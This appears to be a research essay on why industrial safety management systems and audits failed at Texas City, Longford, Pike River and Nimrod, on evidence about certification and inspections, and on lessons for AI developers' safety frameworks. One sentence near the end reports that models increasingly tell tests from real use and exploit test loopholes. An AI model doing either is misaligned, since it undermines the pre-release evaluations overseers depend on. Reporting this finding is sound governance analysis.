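As in the mines, old disputes and rapid turnover of managers had damaged trust. Texas City had gone through eight plant managers in six years. Managers and workers had much better relations at Cherry Point, in Washington state, but the panel worried that staff there were overconfident and sometimes hostile to safety programmes from head office.

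The survey recorded what people believed rather than the condition of the equipment. The panel found no suitable existing survey and wrote its own questions, so it could not compare BP with other companies or 2006 with earlier years. Before the survey, BP had closed Texas City for six months after a hurricane warning in September 2005, inspected everything and begun to restart it one unit at a time. Managers said attitudes had greatly improved during the restart, so the operators' answers may understate how bad things were before the explosion.

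### Longford: a favourable audit before the explosion

On 25 September 1998, an explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Victoria, Australia, killed two workers and injured eight. Much of Victoria lost its gas supply for about two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped, leaving a heat exchanger so cold that its steel turned brittle. When operators let warm oil back in, the exchanger cracked and released vapour, which caught fire.

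Esso blamed the operators for the explosion, but the Royal Commission, which reported in 1999, found the company at fault because it had neither trained them to recognise the danger nor given them a procedure for dealing with it.

The plant ran under a detailed management system from Esso's parent company, Exxon, which required staff to identify hazards and assess the risks. Esso had planned a systematic study of what could go wrong in the oldest of Longford's three gas plants, where the explosion happened, but repeatedly postponed it and never did it. About six months before the explosion, an Exxon team reviewed Esso's use of the system and judged it favourably. The commissioners found the system's manuals repetitive and hard to understand. They had the impression that administering the system had become an activity in its own right, with little connection to work in the plant.

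Parts of the plant had become dangerously cold about a month earlier, but nobody filed an incident report on this warning sign, so managers had no record that might have prompted them to investigate. Esso's injury figures were also excellent. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who gave evidence to the commission, later pointed out that no injury at Esso had kept anyone off work in 1997.

### Pike River: hundreds of documents and unread gas reports

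The Pike River coal mine in New Zealand had a cruder paper system. Methane exploded there on 19 November 2010 and killed 29 men. The Royal Commission that reported in 2012 found nearly 400 documents in the company's electronic safety system, more than half of them drafts that managers had not fully signed off. The plan for ventilation, which keeps methane from building up, gave important duties to a ventilation engineer, but the mine did not have one.

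Gas readings from underground should have stopped work. In the last 48 days, staff reported methane at explosive concentrations 21 times and at lower but potentially dangerous levels another 27 times. Managers did not assess these reports properly, and mining continued. Some workers bypassed the sensors that would have shut down their machines when methane rose. The company was short of money and had promised investors coal that it was struggling to produce.

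The board's health and safety committee had not met for 13 months. Its chairman assumed that managers had things under control unless they told him otherwise. Consultants who surveyed the mine for insurance that year had raised concerns about gas and ventilation, but the board did not see their report. Government inspectors assumed that the company was obeying the law.

Someone would have had to go through years of computer data to learn how operators actually started the tower at Texas City. The problem at Pike River was easier to find. A director could have discovered it in an afternoon by asking to see the ventilation plan and the latest methane readings. The commission criticised the board for not checking that the mine's safety systems worked.

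### Nimrod: a safety case for a conclusion already held

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review, an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded in 2009 that escaped fuel had most likely touched a very hot air duct. The danger had been present for decades, and the Ministry of Defence had recently paid for a document that should have identified it.

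That document was a safety case, the same kind of evidence-backed argument that Google's framework calls for when a model reaches a threshold. A safety case lists the ways a system could cause harm, estimates how likely and serious each is, and describes how it is controlled. If the remaining risk is low enough, the safety case concludes that the system is acceptably safe. The method is useful only if the people using it are prepared to conclude that it isn't.

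BAE Systems, which was responsible for the Nimrod's design, prepared most of the safety case between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved generally assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway", because it had flown for over thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

Assuming that an aircraft is safe can distort every step of a safety assessment. The search for hazards seems like a formality, and a missing piece of evidence like a filing problem. If a compartment has never had a fire, a fire there seems unlikely. BAE's staff listed the compartment where the Nimrod fire probably began, but they badly underestimated the risk. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet presented the work to the ministry as finished without making these gaps clear. The ministry's Nimrod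 team accepted the safety case, and QinetiQ supported that decision without properly checking BAE's reports.

The aircraft's thirty-year flying record was real but limited evidence. That much flying will reveal most of the common faults, but it is much less likely to reveal rare ones, and it can't show how parts will behave as they age further. The RAF had also added mid-air refuelling after the aircraft entered service. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, which Haddon-Cave counted among the missed warnings.

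Haddon-Cave proposed calling the document a "risk case" instead, so that its writers would start by asking what could make the aircraft dangerous. The review also recommended shorter documents with more input from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A new name would not stop writers from deciding the conclusion first and then arguing for it, but a long document is less likely to satisfy a reviewer who has to look for reasons to reject it.

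### How the gaps stayed hidden

In each case, people treated a record of work as proof that the work had been done. They took a tick to mean that someone had considered staffing, and a finished safety case to mean that someone had dealt with the hazards. The records were often false or incomplete, but few of the people who relied on them had to lie. For example, the manager who certified the start-up procedure may never have compared it with an actual start-up.

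Overdue work was particularly easy to misread. Once staff have logged a task, the organisation can show that it knows about the problem, which can feel like having it under control. Esso had scheduled its hazard study, BP's trailer review had a list of outstanding actions, and BAE had marked the Nimrod's hazards as open. Each entry correctly showed that the work was unfinished, but none stopped people using the plant, the trailer or the aircraft in the meantime.

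Summaries then removed details that might have alarmed someone. A board can't read every shift report, so managers have to select and combine them. But an average across five refineries can look acceptable even when one is dangerous, and managers naturally prefer to report progress. A single reassuring number, such as the injury rate, makes this worse because directors who receive it may think they have already asked about safety. At Pike River, the absence of bad news was enough to reassure directors.

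### Would the same gaps turn up at safe plants?

Inquiries examine only organisations where something went wrong, and investigators know the outcome. In their paper on the limits of audits, *Is It Time, in the Process Industry, to Question the Limits*, Le Coze and Dupré warn that investigators see connections that were invisible to people at the time. They also cite the view that the conditions found before disasters would apply to any modern organisation, successful or not, and quote one researcher as saying that "most organisations operate in a degraded mode most of the time".

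The Texas City evidence gives this argument considerable support. Operators had overfilled the same tower in 14 earlier start-ups without an explosion. The disaster also required a faulty gauge, a backup alarm that failed, a vent stack with no flare to burn off the vapour, an ignition source and trailers full of people nearby. An investigator would have found much the same gap between procedure and practice after any of the earlier start-ups.

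The Baker Panel also looked at four refineries that had not suffered such a disaster and found serious process safety deficiencies at all of them. Operators at Toledo responded more negatively than those at Texas City to three of the four statements in the table. A fire at Toledo killed two workers in 2022, but a survey taken 16 years earlier can hardly count as a prediction of it.

At Whiting, in Indiana, the panel's reviewers found that pressure had built up behind seven of eight rupture disks, thin plates that burst to relieve excess pressure in a tower. Trapped pressure can stop a disk from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the fault in every quarterly log for two years. The reviewers considered it an imminent hazard and told managers at once, and BP quickly corrected it. If the tower had exploded first, an inquiry would probably have highlighted those logs as ignored warnings.

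All five refineries belonged to BP, so they cannot show how common such gaps are at other companies. The panel doubted that the problems were limited to BP but made no findings about other firms. *The impact of the BP baker report* surveyed 384 subscribers to a process safety mailing list, who thought the findings applied to other plants too. Their opinion is informed, but nobody inspected those plants to check it.

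Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. A 2003 BP study listed the 80 most serious major accident risks at Texas City, and none involved the unit that exploded two years later. The 2002 study correctly warned of a major accident, but most of the extra spending it proposed was for storage tanks, docks and utilities. An executive who had acted on both documents might have spent heavily and still left the tower unchanged.

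But the gaps were visible without hindsight. BP's rules required a hazard review for every trailer, and nine of the ten had none. Anyone could have confirmed this in February 2005, before the accident in March. Whether people broke a rule does not depend on the outcome, though knowing the outcome affects how much importance investigators give to the broken rule and how harshly they judge the people who broke it.

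These inquiries are therefore good evidence of how a gap between documents and practice develops, and how it can stay hidden from auditors and directors for years. They cannot show how often such a gap leads to disaster. If nine in ten refineries had overdue inspections, finding some at a refinery that exploded would reveal little about why it exploded. To estimate the danger, researchers would need to check many plants for the same faults, including plants that never had an accident, preferably before anyone knew which plants would have one.

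Some precautions, such as not putting office workers 121 feet from a vent, make sense even without an estimate of how often towers overflow. After Texas City, the CSB urged the industry to protect contractors in trailers. A refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, had already moved its contractors' trailers off the site in the early 2000s, and from 2013 it required blast-resistant trailers during maintenance. Nobody died when the refinery exploded in 2018.

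## Do safety management systems and audits reduce accidents?

Most workplaces with a safety management system never have a disaster, so no one holds an inquiry into them. But researchers can compare their accident records with those of workplaces without such a system, and test whether audits and inspections reduce accidents. Most of these studies count injuries, because explosions are too rare to show a clear pattern even across thousands of plants.

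### Do safe firms join, or do firms become safer?

A company can hire an outside body to certify that its safety management system meets a published standard. OHSAS 18001, a widely used standard that became the basis for the current one, ISO 45001, required a workplace to set up certain procedures and use them. It set no limit on the number of injuries, so a dangerous factory could be certified if it had the required procedures and used them.

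Certified workplaces may have fewer injuries because the system prevents accidents, because safe workplaces are more likely to apply (selection), or both. A customer looking for a safe supplier can use the certificate either way, since certified workplaces are safer. But a government deciding whether to make such systems compulsory needs to know the cause, because forcing a dangerous factory to get a certificate will help only if the system itself prevents accidents.

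Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, found evidence of both in the United States by combining certification companies' records with injury figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics collects from employers. To look for selection, they examined injuries before certification. In an early version of the study, described in LRQA's *The Future in Focus* (2022), each extra injury or illness lowered by 21% the odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years.

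To isolate the effect of the system, the researchers matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how much injuries changed in each group. Suppose that two factories both start with ten injuries a year. If the certified one falls to seven and the other to nine, the researchers would attribute the difference of two to certification. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out any steady advantage that certified workplaces already had and any trend that affects everyone. The researchers found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%. The analysis covered roughly 300 certified workplaces, according to BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance*. BSI and LRQA both sell certification, so they have an interest in the result, but they did not carry out the study.

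Matching cannot remove every difference between the two groups. A company might seek a certificate because it has just hired a manager who cares about safety. Injuries would then probably fall after certification even if the certificate had no effect.

Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, reached a less favourable conclusion about certification in Denmark. Certified workplaces had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents than similar workplaces, but the gap already existed two years before certification and was almost the same three years afterwards. The data don't show whether safer workplaces were more likely to apply or whether workplaces became safer while preparing for the certificate. In the second case, the system did help, but a study that starts counting at the date of certification would miss the improvement.

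Several Canadian provinces offer a Certificate of Recognition to employers that pass a voluntary audit of their safety management system. Certified employers can pay lower premiums for workers' compensation insurance and, in some industries, get preference when bidding for contracts. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) studied the programme in Alberta, and *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) studied it in Ontario. Both papers compared changes at certified firms with changes at similar uncertified firms.

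| Study | Certified group | Comparison group | What the researchers counted | Change after certification, relative to comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viswanathan and colleagues | About 300 US workplaces | Similar workplaces | All injuries and illnesses | 20% fewer |
| Dyreborg and colleagues | 805 Danish workplaces | 12,297 workplaces | Severe accidents | No further fall |
| McLeod and Macpherson | 14,377 Alberta firms | 11,338 firms | Lost-time injuries | 14% greater fall |
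| Macpherson and McLeod | 346 Ontario firms | 310 firms | Lost-time injuries | 28% greater fall |

The Canadian figures may partly reflect employers giving injured workers lighter work, which lowers the lost-time rate without preventing injuries. In Ontario, certified firms did no better than others on injuries that required no time off work. In Alberta, the rate of disabling injuries fell by only 3% more at certified firms than at others, a much smaller difference than for the lost-time rate. The American results are more reassuring. Viswanathan and colleagues found that cases in which an employer moved an injured worker to another job or restricted the person's duties fell by 24%. Those cases should have risen if employers had merely been giving injured people lighter work.

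The benefit also varied widely by industry and firm size. In Ontario it appeared in construction, especially at larger firms, but Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in other industries or at small firms. They warn that even the benefit in construction may be due to differences between certified and uncertified firms that they could not measure. Such differences do not always make certification look better. Two earlier Spanish studies that LRQA mentions found that workplaces seeking certification had worse records than others.

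Averages can also hide paper systems. *Differences in occupational health and safety efforts* (2022) surveyed 4,202 Danish workplaces and found that a small group of the certified ones reported plenty of formal safety activity but little specific prevention. The researchers read this as a possible sign of decoupling. The true number of such workplaces may well be higher, because respondents were describing their own.

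### The chemical industry's own programme

In 1989 the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to adopt. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people earlier in the decade, and the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The programme included more than 100 management practices, but firms set their own targets. One practice was "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a firm could in principle satisfy by using less paper in its offices.

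Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. Nobody outside the firm had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the programme, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox (2000) wrote *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

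King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's reported emissions of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and type. The firms that joined were dirtier than others in the same line of business, so selection ran in the opposite direction from the American OHSAS study. A dirty firm has more to gain from a respectable label, particularly if outsiders cannot easily tell which members deserve it.

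Emissions fell faster across the industry after the programme began, but members improved no faster than they had before. In the simplest comparison, they improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox ran a stricter test of whether firms' rate of improvement changed after they joined or left. That test had little data to draw on, since membership grew only from 130 firms to 160. The evidence that members gained no advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that the programme slowed their improvement. Members may also have appeared dirtier than they were because they reported their emissions more carefully.

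*Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, was much more positive. It covered 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 of these accidents a year for every 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But the raw figures would hide any benefit if firms with dangerous plants were more likely to join.

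To deal with this, the researchers looked for something that would encourage a firm to join without otherwise affecting its accidents, which economists call an instrumental variable. They found one in pollution law. The government was already forcing firms to cut hazardous air pollutants, so firms that released a high proportion of these could meet the programme's pollution pledge at little extra cost and gain good publicity by joining. If plants whose owners joined for this reason have fewer accidents than their other characteristics would predict, the programme probably caused the difference. By this estimate, Responsible Care reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%.

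The 69% estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. According to the model, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants without the programme, nearly four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. For accidents that involved process safety or breaches of rules related to the programme's codes, the model puts the rate without the programme at 6.70. These are a subset of all accidents, so their rate cannot be higher than the overall rate, and at least one of the two estimates must be badly off. Both effects are significant only at the 10% level, a looser test than researchers usually apply, and the effect on fatal accidents is not significant. The analysis rests on 304 accidents. It gives some reason to think that selection was hiding a benefit, but not that the benefit was anywhere near 69%.

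In a companion study of 3,278 plants, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, the same researchers, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), report that members did not cut their toxic releases. They suggest that the programme may have prevented accidents without reducing pollution because firms gain more from preventing accidents. Preventing an accident saves money on liability and insurance, and managers can achieve a lot just by being more attentive. Reducing pollution often means buying new equipment, and if the pollution is legal the firm may gain little in return. On this account, a self-written system works best for harms that the firm would itself pay for. The researchers conclude that such programmes should complement government regulation.

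King and Lenox thought that Responsible Care lacked an informed outsider who could impose penalties. They contrasted it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another's safety. The institute had twice shown its assessment of a member to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown, so members knew that a bad report could close a plant. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain the whole difference between the two programs.

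Responsible Care later moved in the direction they recommended, and from 2005 it required members to have their management systems certified by a third party. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, followed 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in accidents at members' plants with the change at other plants. It found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents.

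Bringing in outside certifiers produced no obvious improvement in safety. Accidents are so rare that a moderate improvement could easily go unnoticed. Members may also have already made the easiest improvements by 2005, or the certifiers may have examined the systems only on paper.

### What happens when planning is compulsory?

Studying laws that require every plant to plan avoids the problem that cleaner firms may be the ones that volunteer. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) used this approach to study management-based regulation. Fourteen American states had passed laws requiring plants that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. The laws did not prescribe specific measures or how much plants had to cut pollution.

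Bennear found that plants subject to these states' planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than plants elsewhere and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. So requiring firms to plan can change what they do even when they decide what the plan says. One explanation is that some plants had never looked for savings and found cheap ones once they had to look.

However, states that pass such laws may also have stricter inspectors or more determined environmental groups, whose influence is hard to separate from that of the laws. Toxic releases are also much easier to measure than the chance of an explosion. A plant manager who writes a plan to use less solvent can see from the next year's purchases whether it worked.

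### How can an audit miss a paper system?

The researchers Blewett and O'Keeffe describe five ways in which safety audits fail:

- Auditors leave out the workers, who know how people actually do the job.
- Staff produce paperwork for the audit that serves no other purpose.
- The score becomes the goal, especially if managers' rewards depend on it.
- People are confused about the criteria, so a good result may not mean what its readers think it means.
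- Auditors lack independence or skill.

An auditor can make several of these mistakes at once and still appear careful. An auditor who counted the safety cards that miners had filled in at home, for example, would have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to ask a few miners when they had filled in their cards, if they trusted the auditor enough to answer.

An audit that finds real faults may still not make anyone safer. Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae studied what audit findings lead to. Bateman, of the New Zealand magazine *Safeguard*, summarises Hutchinson's research as showing that audits were poor at picking up weak signals of disaster, and gave comfort more than they identified serious problems to fix. For example, if an auditor notices that the form for testing a valve is out of date, a manager can replace the form within a week and close the finding. That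 would satisfy the audit even if nobody had tested the valve.

Some audit scores are related to injury rates. *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (Institute for Work & Health, 2019) describes a study, led by McLeod, of audit scores from construction firms in British Columbia, where a firm needs 80% to earn its Certificate of Recognition. Firms that scored between 96% and 100% had clearly and consistently different injury rates from those that had just passed. Six of the audit's 14 parts accounted for most of the difference, notably those on investigating incidents and on assessing and controlling hazards. Customers who learn only that a firm has passed don't know its scores, or whether high marks elsewhere made up for weak hazard control.

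The value of an audit pass depends on how much more often good sites pass than bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 sites have paper systems and 700 have systems that people use. An auditor who reads only documents passes 95% of both groups, because the paper sites also have good documents. That makes 285 paper sites and 665 others. Of the 950 sites that pass, 30% have paper systems, the same share as before the audit, so a pass is no evidence that people use a site's system.

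Now suppose that the auditor watches people work, talks to them in private and tests some of the equipment. This audit passes 120 of the 300 paper sites (40%) and 630 of the 700 others (90%). Of the 750 sites that pass, 16% have paper systems, about half the share among all 1,000 sites. A fail is even more informative, because 180 of the 250 sites that fail, or 72%, have paper systems. The other 70 fail unfairly, which is one reason companies may resist such audits.

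The documentary audit fails 50 sites, which makes it look stricter than it is. Of those, 15 have paper systems, which is again 30%. Raising the pass mark would fail more sites, but the result would be no more informative unless sites with paper systems also tended to have worse paperwork, but at the mines and refineries the paperwork was often the part that people had taken care of.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

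A good audit method can still fail if the site chooses its auditor. In the invented example, suppose half of the 180 paper sites that failed the stricter audit find a more lenient auditor who passes them. The number of paper sites with a pass rises from 120 to 210, and their share of all passes from 16% to 25%. Sites with paper systems have the most reason to look for a lenient auditor, so letting sites choose weakens the audit for the sites it is meant to catch.

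In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants similarly chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported illegal emissions might not be hired again. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment to test what would happen without that pressure. One group of plants kept the existing arrangement. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central fund. They also had some of the readings repeated, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy.

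Under the existing arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the limit. Plants also cut their pollution in response, by 0.21 standard deviations, which is modest compared with the ordinary variation in readings.

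This is some of the strongest evidence on auditing because plants were randomly assigned to the new rules, so cleaner plants could not choose to join and dirtier ones could not opt out. The auditors also reported much more accurately once they had an incentive to, which shows that a lack of skill was not their main problem.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Auditors were randomly assigned and paid from a central fund, so plants could no longer choose them or control their fees. But the repeat readings may have mattered just as much, because an auditor who expects to be checked has good reason to be honest whoever pays. Copying only the central fund might therefore bring a smaller improvement.

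Pollution is also unusually easy to check. Someone can repeat a measurement at the same chimney with the same equipment to see whether the first reading was plausible. But two honest auditors might well disagree about whether a refinery's hazard review was thorough, and neither could prove the other wrong. Making auditors independent removes a reason to lie, but an independent auditor who reads only documents would still pass 95% of the paper sites in the example.

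### Do government inspections make workplaces safer?

Government inspectors, unlike most auditors, can order changes and impose penalties. Whether their inspections work is hard to measure, because inspectors tend to visit places where something has gone wrong. A workplace that has had an unusually bad year will often have a better one next, even without an inspection. A simple comparison before and after the visit would make that return to normal look like an effect of the inspection.

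California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which avoids this problem. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that were not chosen. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival.

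The 9% fall after random inspections is smaller than the 20% that Viswanathan and colleagues attribute to OHSAS certification, but the evidence for it is stronger. A company might seek certification because it has a keen new safety manager, who might have made it safer anyway, whereas the Californian workplaces were chosen for inspection at random. The interventions also differ. Certification involves setting up and running a whole management system, while an inspection may last only a short time and end with a list of things to fix. The measurable effect of these inspections suggests that many employers had left fairly simple dangers in place.

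Inspectors are best at finding dangers they can see, such as a missing guard on a machine. The California results concern ordinary workplace injuries, so they are little help in judging whether an inspector could have spotted the failing level gauge at Texas City. Finding that fault would have taken more time and more knowledge of the process than noticing a missing guard.

Mine inspectors in New South Wales, Australia, had a closer and more difficult relationship with the companies they regulated. *Regulation and the role of trust* (Gunningham and Sinclair, 2009) describes how the inspectors had traditionally advised mines and tried to persuade them to improve. After a mining disaster, politicians pressed the inspectors to be much tougher, and they turned to deterrence.

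Both approaches had drawbacks. Friendly inspectors risked regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to control. An inspector who sees the same managers regularly may accept their view of what is reasonable and hesitate to punish people who seem to be trying. But Gunningham and Sinclair judge that the tough approach could be equally counterproductive. Inspectors depend on managers and miners to tell them what happens underground between visits. A manager who expects to be prosecuted has good reason to call a lawyer before describing a near miss, so the inspector may learn less about the danger than under the old system.

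Their fieldwork is better evidence of how relations changed than of which approach led to fewer deaths. It also doesn't contradict the California study, because we can't infer from the benefit of an occasional visit how often inspectors should prosecute companies they deal with all the time. California's lottery may even help with trust, since a manager has less reason to take an inspection as an accusation if everyone knows the workplace was chosen at random.

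## Which findings carry over to AI developers?

An AI developer is more like a university research laboratory than a mine or a refinery. The work consists mostly of writing code, running experiments and reading the results, and specialists have a good deal of freedom in how they do it. An inspector can see whether a machine in a mine has its guard, but would see very little by inspecting an AI developer in the same way.

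### A committed university with 3,000 violations

In *Governing the gap*, Huising and Silbey (2011) describe Eastern, their name for an American research university with more than 500 laboratories. It had no record of a spill, leak or toxic emission when the federal Environmental Protection Agency inspected it in 1999. The inspectors recorded more than 3,000 violations in five days. The agency and the university regarded all but one as minor. The agency thought the main failure was that departments had no uniform practices and nobody could tell who was responsible for what.

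Eastern agreed in a legal settlement to build a safety management system within five years, and a team of researchers observed the work from 2001 to 2007. The university's leaders believed in the project and spent freely on it, so the difficulties that followed can't be blamed on their cynicism. That makes the case useful for judging AI developers whose leaders say they care about safety.

The university hired coordinators to inspect the laboratories with a checklist. One question was "Are chemicals stored appropriately when not in use?", but nobody had defined "appropriately" or "not in use". The university's safety specialists knew how to interpret such rules, but they had seen many management fads. One said they had learned to "ignore it until it goes away", and they carried on as before.

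Scientists also wanted to know what they could pour down the drain. Some thought tanks in the basement would purify whatever they poured. This had been true in one old building, where the specialists had therefore allowed more substances down the drain. Scientists who moved elsewhere kept the habit and taught it to their students, although many of the other buildings had no tanks. The coordinators worked this out by questioning scientists, specialists and maintenance staff and by studying building plans. They had a sticker put above the sinks listing 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain. Everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that no single rule could suit every laboratory, but the coordinators preferred a cruder rule that people would follow.

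An AI developer could easily make the same mistake as the scientists. Staff may keep using a test out of habit after a change in the models has made it inadequate.

Huising and Silbey identify three conditions that let the coordinators succeed. Government inspectors were going to return, the coordinators had plenty of unscheduled time, and their managers left them free to investigate. Safety staff at an AI developer may have the freedom, but they are unlikely to have the time if a new model is always about to come out. The government agency certified Eastern's compliance in the seventh year, but the university's senior administrators credited the success to a few talented individuals and didn't notice how much the coordinators relied on one another. They could have broken up the group without realising what they were losing.

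The study covered one university and found better compliance, but it did not show that accidents fell. Results may also vary within a university. *Why do laws need to be practical?* (Silbey, 2019) describes biologists and chemists responding in distinctive ways to the regulation of their laboratories. A framework may likewise work in one of a developer's teams and exist only on paper in another.

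### Who can tell a star researcher to stop?

In December 2008 Sheri Sangji, a 23-year-old technician at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns when a chemical that ignites in air spilled from a syringe. She was not wearing a lab coat. Two months earlier, university inspectors had told the professor in charge that people in the laboratory were not wearing the required coats, but the inspectors did not return to check whether anything had changed.

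In *Rank Has Its Privileges*, Basbug, Cavicchi and Silbey (2022) examined whether powerful scientists were more likely to ignore such warnings. They analysed 5,057 violations that inspectors recorded in 236 laboratories at a large American university between 2006 and 2010. Laboratories averaged 6.6 violations a year. After the researchers allowed for laboratory size, department, publications and other differences, tenured professors' laboratories had about three more violations a year than those of untenured scientists.

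Well-funded laboratories also had more violations, and once the researchers accounted for funding, the gap between tenured and untenured scientists disappeared. Funding therefore seems to predict violations better than tenure does. The same laboratory had 5.6 more violations in years when its funding was among the university's top 5% than in years when it was below the median. But better-funded laboratories also do more work that can go wrong, and the researchers could only partly adjust for that.

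Their interviews with safety staff help explain the pattern. Some senior scientists denied that the rules mattered, some disputed what the inspectors had found, and others handed the problem to a student. One had let the same faults recur for years because he "didn't think they were important". Only a small minority of scientists were this difficult. After repeated failures, the university would threaten to close a laboratory. This always got a response, although the university had never closed one for safety violations.

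An AI developer's most valued researchers may be in a similar position. They bring in money and prestige, and safety staff may have to ask them to delay work the company badly wants. A company does have more power over its researchers than a university has over tenured professors, and a chief executive who wants a test finished can order it. But if the chief executive wants to skip the test, the safety staff have the same problem as the university's inspectors.

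The people bound by safety rules may also help write them. *Constructing Consequences for Noncompliance* (Huising and Silbey, 2013) follows the committee that decided what should happen when someone at Eastern broke the rules. Over hundreds of hours of negotiation, its draft grew from three pages to twelve, mainly through added qualifications, hedging language and guiding principles. Scientists feared that the system would automatically turn small lapses into serious ones, so minor incidents left no written record. One committee member pointed out that a person could get five oral warnings from five people for the same fault, and nobody would know.

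Before the official audit, the safety staff held a practice audit and chose people they expected to do badly, partly to make the auditors less likely to pick them later. The auditors found that the system fully complied with the settlement, but they also learned that many professors knew little about it.

Even so, Huising and Silbey conclude that laboratory practice reached a high standard, because support staff around the professors dealt with problems for them. A safety team at an AI developer could protect the public in the same way, by catching what researchers overlook. But this protection would weaken if the company cut the team's staff or gave it more work than it could handle.

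### How AI developers differ

Mine managers often resented standards that head office imposed on them. AI developers write their own frameworks, which should make the rules harder to dismiss as an outsider's bad idea. But a researcher may still feel that the company's policy staff imposed them.

In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to rely mainly on fixed rules. They compare such rules to roadside guardrails, which help only if someone knows where the road goes, and management-based regulation to a dog's leash, which allows movement as long as someone holds it. A regulator could still add specific rules for well-understood problems, such as requiring a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm, and could demand more where an AI tool has already caused trouble.

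Coglianese and Crum cite the American pollution-planning laws and a fall in foodborne illness after food producers had to plan for hazards as evidence that this kind of regulation can work. Officials can count illnesses and toxic releases every year, but they have no such count for the catastrophes that frontier frameworks address. The case for letting developers write their own rules therefore carries over to AI more easily than the evidence that such rules reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum also warn that firms may "go through the motions" without continuing oversight, and they want regulators or other outsiders to audit them.

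Developers also revise their rules unusually often. The International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, whereas Anthropic's framework reached version 3.4 within about three years. BP's managers never corrected the start-up procedure at Texas City, even though it didn't work. A developer can correct such a rule quickly, but it can also quickly relax a rule that has become inconvenient.

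Outsiders need to know why a developer chose a rule to judge whether a later change corrects the rule or weakens it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks dealt with frontier models more directly than the standards did, but they often didn't explain why a threshold was set where it was. Most also gave vague information, or none, about whether the people responsible would have enough resources.

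AI's hazards are much less well understood than those in a mine. Engineers know at what concentrations methane explodes, but nobody knows exactly how capable a model must be before it makes a major attack likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly while the systems improve rapidly. It also says that testing models before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. The best mines did well largely by taking known precautions seriously, but an AI developer could be just as conscientious and still fail.

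In other industries, regulators often say how much risk is acceptable. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, give the example of American aviation, where the government limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. They found that no AI developer had explicitly set a comparable limit. One limit they suggest as an example is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then work out how strong its safeguards must be for a model with a given level of dangerous ability. If the safeguards fell short, it would have to stop development until they improved.

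Such a limit would make it much harder for a developer to accept more risk without saying so. Google's framework sets no such limit, so it leaves more room to do that. But a developer that set one would have to rely heavily on expert estimates, and a precise figure could give false comfort, as BP's injury rate did.

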